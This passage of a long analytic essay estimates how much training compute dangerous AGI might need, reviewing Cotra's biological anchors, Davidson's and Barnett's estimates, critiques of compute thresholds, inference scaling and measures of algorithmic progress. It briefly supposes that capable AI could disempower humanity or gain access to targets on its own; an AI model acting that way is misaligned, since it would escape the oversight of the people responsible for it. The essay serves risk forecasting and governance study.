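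Cotra then lowered the probability that a small training run would be enough, on economic grounds. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She argued that if that much compute, or a little more, could train a system that would transform the economy, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime anchor's median above its original 10^27 FLOP.

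Cotra presents the combined distribution as a graph and gives no figure for 10^26, but her numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Half of the lifetime anchor's probability originally lay below 10^27, and her correction removed most of that half. If the original probability was spread evenly over each factor of ten in the range she marked down, about 16% of the corrected distribution lies at or below 10^26. Since the anchor has a weight of 5%, it contributes a little under one percentage point. The short-horizon anchor has a smaller share of its probability at or below 10^26 but four times the weight, and contributes about one point. The other anchors add little. Cotra's report therefore implies a chance of roughly 2%, perhaps a point more or less, that 10^26 FLOP would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020.

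Much of that depends on the 5% weight given to the lifetime anchor, which is a judgement. A weight of 30% would make the total about 5% or 6%.

### Davidson's ten billion and Barnett's million

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a median estimate of about 10^36 FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, which is ten billion times 10^26. The estimate means that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI if they had suddenly received that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

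He was mainly interested in how AI would progress toward AGI. He guessed that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Under his central estimates, the weaker system would need 10^32 FLOP.

Barnett's figure is lower and refers to later algorithms. In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the estimate is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, 10^26 FLOP is two standard deviations below the middle, which again gives about a 2% chance that it would be enough. Barnett knew Cotra's work well, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation,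 but he reached his figure from a different starting point.

### How long can a machine pass for human?

That starting point was the "direct approach", which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023 and which underlies Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*. The approach uses scaling laws to set an upper bound on the compute requirement. If a judge reads paper after paper and can't tell whether a scientist or a model wrote them, the model's papers must be about as good as the scientists'. *Now this is forecasting*, a post explaining the method, describes this step as treating indistinguishable output as equal competence.

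The link to compute runs through the loss. Part of a model's loss reflects the fact that nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder, here called Δ, comes from the model's own shortcomings, and it shrinks as training compute grows. Δ also equals the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge who is comparing the two possible authors. A judge who starts out undecided needs about 2.3 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 10) to favour one author by ten to one. The length of text needed, in tokens, is therefore

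n ≈ s × 2.3 / Δ(C)

where s is the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one.

A scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 puts Δ at roughly 0.1 for a well-balanced run of 10^26 FLOP, and implies that Δ falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is compute. An ideal judge would then spot the model after about 23 tokens. If a human judge needs fifty times as much text, which is only an assumption, they would spot it after about 1,150 tokens, or two pages. To pass for human over a 20,000-token paper, the model would need a Δ about 17 times smaller, which would take more than 100 million times the compute, or around 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

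The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling s cuts the compute about a hundredfold, and a passage ten times as long needs about five million times as much. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early version of the idea, gives a correspondingly wide range. Its central estimate is between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP for 2022 algorithms, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40.

An AI doesn't have to copy every habit of human prose to do good science, so the true requirement could be far below the bound. Barnett himself lowered the method's result by a few orders of magnitude to reach 10^32 FLOP. Developers also no longer rely on text prediction alone, and we can't use a scaling law for text prediction to estimate how much reinforcement learning on real tasks would reduce the compute needed.

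The compute needed could also exceed the bound. A model could imitate a paper well without being able to do the months of work it reports. A balanced run of 10^34 FLOP would also need about 10^18 tokens, some 80,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Nobody has that much human text or knows whether the scaling law would hold so far beyond the experiments behind it.

An upper bound gives only limited support to the case against 10^26 FLOP, because it shows that some amount of compute would suffice but leaves open how much less might do. Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended Cotra's report in similar terms, as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. The part of her report most relevant to small runs is therefore the commercial argument that somebody would have noticed if they were enough.

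### A higher bar than dangerous AGI

None of these estimates was designed to give the compute needed for dangerous AGI. Cotra estimated the requirement for transformative AI, which would make world output grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Davidson estimated when AI could perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, given at most a year for organisations to adapt their work to it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* measures AI by its effect on the world, especially the automation of labour, and doesn't require a single system that can do everything. The direct approach uses human-level scientific work as its threshold.

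An AI system could meet the direct bar without meeting any of these definitions. It might need great skill at hacking and planning to disrupt key societal functions, but it wouldn't need to be able to do the job of an accountant or a family doctor. Davidson thought AI able to replace all human cognitive labour could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. That makes his threshold more than enough for dangerous AGI, and a system well below it could also qualify.

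The bar for automating research could be lower still. One participant in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected to Barnett that automating machine-learning research is a much smaller task than automating the entire economy, and that superintelligence might come before full automation. Davidson also assumed that AI could automate software and hardware research and development somewhat more easily than the rest of the economy.

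Davidson's median estimate is that AI would need about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms to do cognitive work as a whole. If AI research were among the first fifth of tasks that AI could do, the requirement for it would be about 10^32 FLOP, which is still a million times 10^26. Without better algorithms, lowering the bar to AI research would bring the requirement down to 10^26 only if AI research took ten billion times less compute than cognitive work as a whole.

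### Much faster than forecast

Cotra expected better methods to shift the whole distribution downwards, and she wrote that some of it might lie below 10^23 FLOP in later years. But she expected the shift to be slow. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total gain. For the lifetime anchor, the median would fall to 10^26 FLOP only by 2100.

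The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Cotra's report had given a median of 2053 for transformative AI. Davidson used the same distribution for the compute requirement but added larger budgets and AI's help with AI research, and got a median of 2043. Alexander finds that Cotra's picture of steady, measurable progress through more compute has held up well, but her dates haven't. Informed guesses now mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and her model had given less than a 10% chance of AGI by the middle of that range.

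Alexander explains the error using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which draws on Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans for the following years. Cotra and Davidson had expected the effective compute of the largest runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate they had forecast for effective compute. Algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, while they had assumed about 1.3. Over five years, the forecast rate would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the actual rate by about 140,000.

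Algorithms account for about three quarters of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had said that she spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who measured the compute needed to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. By 2019 that compute had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander says later work suggests the opposite, with efficiency rising slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and much faster on hard ones.

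Crox found that Davidson's model, updated with Epoch's numbers, predicts AGI in 2030. Like the forecasts Aguirre cited, that date assumes training runs keep growing. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and ten years of 3.6-fold annual growth would bring the largest run to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, several hundred times 10^26. For a run of fixed size, only the correction to algorithmic progress matters. The table shows when each median estimate would fall to 10^26 FLOP at the assumed pace and at the measured one. It omits Cotra's ceilings.

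| Median estimate | At 1.3-fold a year | At 3.0-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime anchor: 10^28 in 2020 | 2038 | 2024 |
| Short horizon: 10^31 in 2020 | 2064 | 2030 |
| Barnett: 10^32 in 2023 | 2076 | 2036 |
| Medium horizon: 3 × 10^34 in 2020 | 2094 | 2038 |
| Davidson: 10^36 in 2020 | 2108 | 2041 |

The faster pace brings most of these dates forward by several decades, but all except the lifetime anchor's still fall in the 2030s or later. The earlier dates also depend on efficiency continuing to triple for as long as two decades and on the gains applying fully to whatever skills AGI needs. However, these medians are for thresholds higher than dangerous AGI, and the chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough starts rising long before the median falls to that level. A hundredfold gain in efficiency raises Barnett's 2% chance to about 9%.

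Cotra's commercial argument can also be updated. By late 2025 the largest training run had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that run's effective compute was around 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy hadn't begun to grow at 20% a year. By her reasoning, the lifetime anchor now deserves a weight of less than 5%. The short-horizon median is still a hundred times higher than the run's effective compute. This is stronger evidence against transformative AI than against dangerous AGI because, as Davidson warned in Open Philanthropy's *Takeoff speeds report*, economic signs might appear only long after AI had acquired dangerous abilities.

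Alexander thinks the record has also settled part of the argument about horizons. AI systems already manage most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take an hour, and they aren't AGI, so he concludes that a horizon of seconds can't be enough. But Cotra's H is the length of a training example, and a finished model may be able to handle much longer tasks. She had listed this possibility as a reason her long-horizon estimate might be too high. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next token can now work for hours at a stretch, which is some evidence that training on short examples can produce longer-horizon abilities, although developers have also added reinforcement learning on longer tasks. If anything, this supports the lower-compute end of her range.

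### The quarrel over the method

Yudkowsky had rejected the approach years before these figures were available. He saw no reason to infer an artificial system's compute needs from the brain's computing power, let alone evolution's, since brains and artificial systems work so differently. He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed. Alexander's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, describes Yudkowsky's challenge to play Go at a professional level with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. At the pace of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, that much extra compute should make up for a decade of research. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with many layers, and Yudkowsky thought the extra compute would not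 have been enough.

Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050 because either existing methods would get there quickly or, if they were going to take until the 2050s, people would find something better first. Alexander grants that this reasoning about dates was basically right, but he doesn't think a better paradigm has appeared. The one notable break he sees since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and he considers it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

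He also partly defends the anchors. The extreme ones roughly cancel out, and the model gives almost the same dates with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He leaves open whether Cotra's averaging worked as intended or she was lucky.

One critic replied that even this half-defence is too generous. Rough estimation works when every input is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly offset one another, and five such errors typically leave the answer wrong by a factor of four or five. It fails when an input has no connection with reality, and averaging over several such inputs only hides the problem. The critic's main example is the evolution anchor, which depends almost entirely on the number of nematodes, a result that should have made the estimator doubt the other anchors too. The critic also thinks long reasoning is the sort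 of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with perhaps ten times the training compute or less, whereas earlier generations had needed about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Another reader answered that long reasoning had given about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people and so can't keep raising progress above the trend.

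Other critics accepted the framework but disputed its inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the pace of algorithmic progress and the price of compute. A range for each would have shown how much the model's results depended on them.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, and Alexander supposes it is earlier by now. Besiroglu left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a startup whose goal is to automate all work. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his co-founder Ege Erdil put AGI at 2045 or later. They find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two.

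If Yudkowsky's objection is right, there are no grounds for placing the compute requirement near 10^32 or 10^36 FLOP, or for the 2% that follows from Cotra's and Barnett's distributions. The commercial evidence would remain that training runs of a given size, with the methods of their day, haven't transformed anything. But that evidence covers only methods people have tried, and a new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind could not be predicted from any trend in efficiency.

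## The case that training compute is the wrong measure

MIRI, Cotra and Barnett disagree by many orders of magnitude about where danger begins, but all express it as an amount of training compute. Some critics object that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Others say that present methods lack something no amount of compute can supply, or that even a very capable model does harm only if it gets access to undefended targets. People who dislike compute thresholds often make all these claims at once, although each has a different consequence for a 10^26 FLOP run. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a Canadian AI company, at least separates doubts about capability from doubts about risk.

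### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known case against compute as a guide to capability, collects examples of small models beating much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

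These comparisons are of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only five times the compute. BLOOM, trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens, took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the smaller Llama. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes a general pattern of developers making models smaller and training them for longer.

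Llama came out seven months after Falcon, and its developers had better data and methods, which may help explain the fivefold gap between the two. Heim and Koessler say that compute tracks capability for a given architecture and training algorithm, but Hooker's examples mostly compare models built in different ways. In the formula E = C × A, her evidence shows that A, the efficiency of the methods, varies a good deal between developers as well as between years, so knowing C alone isn't enough to work out E.

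The correlation between training compute and capability has held up better at the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, report that both compute and time horizon grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizon, a measure from the research group METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The shared trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute, because algorithms also improved over those years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, spending on compute also drives some of the algorithmic progress.

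Hooker's doubts about prediction apply more to some abilities than to others. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling curves to fewer than a hundred models. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, the research bar may be a little easier to forecast than the direct bar.

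If training compute is a poor measure, any estimate of the chance that a 10^26 FLOP run would be dangerous becomes less certain, but not necessarily lower. The effect depends on the starting estimate. Barnett's estimate gives a 2% chance that 10^26 FLOP is enough. If compute is a worse guide than he assumed and his standard deviation should be four orders of magnitude instead of three, the chance rises to 7%. For someone whose median is 10^25 FLOP, widening the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two lowers the chance from 84% to 69%. Runs below the threshold are also uncertain, because if one developer can match another with a fifth of the compute, its run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be as dangerous as the other's run of 10^26.

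### Buying capability after training

Developers can also improve a finished model without another large training run. Hooker cites estimates that techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best, can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP would, with these techniques, perform about as well as a model trained on 10^26 FLOP without them.

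One of the cleanest measurements comes from the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search calls the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. As Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, recounts, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played on its first impressions, about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185. The expected score of the stronger player is

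1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 2,130 points, the version without search should win about one game in 200,000. All of the improvement came from inference compute.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks something similar has been happening to language models since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Research he cites suggests that ten times as much inference compute improves results about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute, though the gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude. For example, he says a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might match one trained on 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. At the ratio he cites, it would match a model trained on somewhere between about 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, if the gains lasted that long. A model trained at MIRI's proposed limit could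 then perform like one trained with a hundred times as much compute, at least on a few tasks.

Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February that more inference at deployment could "derail" rules based on training compute. By October he was more cautious, saying that it could potentially undermine them. He points out that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He suggests that regulators could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models that developers have adapted to reason at length.

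Extra inference also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If every task takes a hundred times as much computation, the cluster that could run 40,000 brain-equivalents can run only 400. This matters more for the research bar, where a laboratory gains a lot from having many researchers at once, than for a catastrophe that depends on a few difficult steps. Ord makes a similar point about misuse. Someone seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon needs very good answers to only a few questions, and heavy inference lets more models produce them.

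Developers can also use inference during training. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In each round it played about 25,000 games against itself using search, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner. The improved network guided the next round's search. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games.

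Ord thinks this kind of self-play could greatly speed up progress if it worked for language models, but as of October 2025 he hadn't seen a lab do it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and *AI as Normal Technology* expects few other domains to gain as much from self-play, though it says code might be one. In any case, self-play is part of training, so it counts towards the 10^26 FLOP and would be a better way to use that compute.

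### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply to Hooker, concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

They think that is good enough for deciding which models to examine. A developer can't reduce training compute without weakening the model unless its methods improve, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the code. Tests of the model itself should then determine most of the precautions. They compare this approach with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a site with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses, even though the number of users doesn't measure the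 harm it does.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, so that each year regulators would examine the top 5% or 10% of models on an index of several measures. This threshold would adjust as methods improved, but it would always select some models, even if none were dangerous, so regulators couldn't use it to determine what a 10^26 FLOP run might produce.

A compute threshold fails as a first filter if many dangerous models fall below it, and Hooker's small models and Ord's calculation raise that possibility. A government may need to lower the threshold or add a second test. Heim and Koessler's defence is about where regulators should start looking, so it has little bearing on estimates of how much compute dangerous AGI would require.

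### The missing ingredient

A more radical objection is that today's methods will never produce AGI, however large the training run, so the compute requirement is infinite for now.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on a different approach. One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In talks in 2025 he compared a language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, about 10^14 bytes, with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. The child's optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has also seen about 10^14 bytes, and has learned from them how objects move and what happens when you push one. LeCun wants systems that use an abstract model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions and plan, and he doesn't think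 next-token prediction will produce them.

He has also argued that errors pile up when a model writes one token after another. If each step is right with probability p, and no later step can repair a mistake, a chain of n steps is right with probability p^n.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes the related complaint that neural networks do well on problems like those they trained on but break down on unfamiliar ones. In 2025 he pointed to an Apple experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Reasoning models solved it with a few discs but failed with about eight or more, although the procedure is the same. Eight discs take at least 255 moves, so a player with 99% accuracy per move and no way to correct mistakes would finish only 8% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, the player would finish 77% of the time.

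That arithmetic suggests models may fail the puzzle as much from unreliability as from an inability to reason, and reliability can improve. Models can also notice mistakes and go back, or write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Current systems work for hours at a stretch, which counts heavily against the simple version of LeCun's error argument. His comparison with the child is harder to assess. People blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of visual data can't be essential, but learning by acting on the world might be.

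Hooker also thinks an architecture limits what scaling can achieve, and that the next big gain in efficiency will probably need a new architecture. Today's networks learn by reducing their average error, so they pick up common patterns early and need far more training for rare ones. They also tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. She notes that nobody could have predicted from pre-2012 methods how image recognition would scale afterward.

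A milder objection is that enough compute would work but nobody could afford it. Around 2022, Marcus cited a calculation in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that reaching the top of one collection of tests by scaling alone would take more than a quarter of America's annual electricity. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* starts from Kaplan's finding that loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If this is the only problem, the requirement is very large, but better methods will gradually reduce it.

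Marcus also suggested in that essay that some abilities might not improve with scale at all. His main example was an experiment by Laura Ruis and colleagues on implied meaning, such as understanding that "I wore gloves" can answer a question about fingerprints. In a later version of the study, they found that the kind of fine-tuning made a large difference, so a fairly small change in method helped a lot on a task where scaling alone had looked unpromising.

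This history makes it hard to say what counts as "present methods". Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) says that frontier laboratories are now adding classical symbolic tools to their systems. If AGI turns out to need these tools, Marcus will have been right that language models alone were not enough, but dangerous AGI could still arrive soon.

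Unlike doubts about prediction, the missing-ingredient view directly lowers the probability that a 10^26 run would be enough today. The effect can be much smaller over several years, because researchers may find the ingredient. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that an ingredient is missing and a 5% chance each year that researchers find it. Suppose they also give a 10^26 run a 50% chance of being enough once it is found, and a 10% chance if nothing was missing. With these invented inputs, the total probability is 4% within a year and about 9% within four years, close to the 10% they would give if they were sure nothing was missing. The 50% isn't outlandish for someone who agrees with LeCun, who thinks children show how much more efficient learning could be. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain, 10^26 FLOP would cover a hundred upbringings.

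### Capability without access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on how people use models than on what models can do. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from making useful products and from the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Companies and governments then have to reorganise their work around such products. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention.

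On this account, a capable model can do harm only through the access it has. Hospitals and power companies adopt new software slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, and they can limit what it controls. Attackers also have to get past defences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email. A model asked to write one has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so mail filters and browsers are better places to stop phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that work whoever or whatever attacks, and they defended it again in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper responds to a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but expects it to become dangerous quickly in many fields, as it has begun to in hacking and biology.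 They admit that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience.

Much of this is persuasive as economics. The blogger oliviahelens, who rejects the overall picture in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety matters. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are setting out a worldview rather than proving a proposition, and they reject rapid takeoff at the outset. Anyone who thinks rapid takeoff is possible will want a separate argument against it.

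Defences affect the direct bar, because whether a system could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how well people have protected the things it would attack. If better security meant that an attacker needed ten times as much effective compute, efficiency gains would take about two years to offset the increase, assuming efficiency triples each year. Slow adoption has little effect on the research bar, because an AI laboratory can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it.

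A system may also obtain access for itself. A University of Sydney commentary attributes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI's poor security governance, and denies that it was a sign of emerging superintelligence. That explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on controls, but the controls failed at one of the companies with the most reason to get them right. In the earlier cost comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly lowers r, the chance that catastrophe follows once a system is capable enough. It has much less effect on q, the chance that the run produces such a system.

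### Ten steps to less than one per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders of OpenAI, shows how far adoption and cost can lower a probability estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

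| Step | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers find algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
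| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The running-cost step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing speed at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within fifteen years. Raising that step's probability from 16% to 80% would raise the overall probability to 2%.

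The usual objection to such a calculation is that the steps are correlated. If ten steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. But the 60% could be an average over two equally likely worlds, one where AGI is easy and each step has a 95% chance, and one where it is hard and each has a 25% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is then about 30%, fifty times higher. Each success is evidence of being in the easy world, so a forecaster who estimates each step given that the earlier ones succeeded should give 60% to the first, 80% to the second, 90% to the third and close to 95% after that.

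Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but say that each of theirs is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today. They also thought some correlations would make success less likely, since countries that saw a rival developing AGI might go to war over it. This answer is reasonable for the later steps, but weaker for running costs. Somebody has to run an algorithm to learn that it produces AGI, presumably on hardware they could afford, so success at the first two steps should make extreme running costs much less likely.

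Even if every figure in the table were right, we could infer little from it about dangerous AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly exclude catastrophes that an AI would need to cause only once, because the cost of running the AI hardly matters for those. A system could meet the direct bar without robots, and a laboratory might pay $2,500 an hour for an AI researcher good enough to design its successor. The steps that still matter are mostly the first two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave those a joint chance of 24% by 2043, but gave no training compute figure for either.

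## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

Most of the dates given so far are based on the assumption that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about threefold a year. Some researchers think it falls much faster. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the higher rate, a requirement of 10^28 FLOP would fall to 10^26 in just over one year instead of four. The estimates differ partly because the data is poor, and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

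### Two ways to measure it

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they usually infer it from the improvement that extra compute can't account for, much as economists infer productivity growth from the output that extra workers and machines can't account for. This requires a release date, a training compute figure and a capability score for each model. Companies often keep the compute figure secret. Long runs of comparable scores are also rare, because the leading models usually score near the maximum on a new test within a year or two.

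The simpler method follows the cheapest models. A researcher picks a test score, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. Suppose four models reach the chosen score:

| Months after the first | Training compute | Used for the line? |
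| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 6 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| 9 | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No, because an earlier model was cheaper |
| 12 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

The best-fit line through the three remaining points falls by 1.2 orders of magnitude in a year, a 17-fold reduction, which means halving about every three months. With so few points, one bad estimate can change the result a lot. If the last model had used twice as much compute as estimated, the reduction would be about 8-fold.

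The other method fits an equation to many models at once. A simple version is

S = k × ln C + b(t)

where S is a model's capability score, C its training compute, and k the amount of capability that extra compute buys. The term b(t) rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer with a fixed compute budget gains Δb in capability. To gain as much from compute alone, the developer would need e^(Δb/k) times as much of it, so that is the year's efficiency gain. This method uses more of the data, but the answer depends on the shape of the equation and is very sensitive to k.

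### Catching up and breaking new ground

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that a fixed compute budget can produce. In the simple equation, both come from the same change in b, and a single efficiency factor describes them.

In practice, catch-up progress is often faster. A developer reproducing a capability already knows it's possible, may know roughly how someone else achieved it, and can train a small model on the outputs of the larger model that first had it. This last technique, distillation, reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't create capabilities that no model has yet.

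A line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute measures catch-up progress, because it starts only once some model has reached that score. A fitted equation comes closer to measuring frontier progress if the researcher tracks b among the most capable models and leaves out distilled ones. Fitting it to models of every size gives an average across the field.

The first dangerous AGI would by definition do something no earlier model had done, so frontier progress determines when a 10^26 FLOP run could produce it. If a larger run produces dangerous AGI first, catch-up progress determines how soon a 10^26 FLOP run could match it. Applying a 60-fold catch-up rate to a capability that no model has reached yet would therefore give a date that is much too early.

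### From image recognition to language models

In the oldest of these measurements, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses their figure as a historical baseline. It also cites a fall of more than 280-fold in two years, but this is in the price of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a knowledge test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

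In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance at image classification halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this result alongside the best-known estimate for language models, which Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Ho's team collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted

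L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−dt)

Here L is the model's loss, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years. Because of the exponential terms, the same N and D give a lower loss each year. One year of progress at rate d reduces the loss as much as multiplying D by e^(d/β) would.

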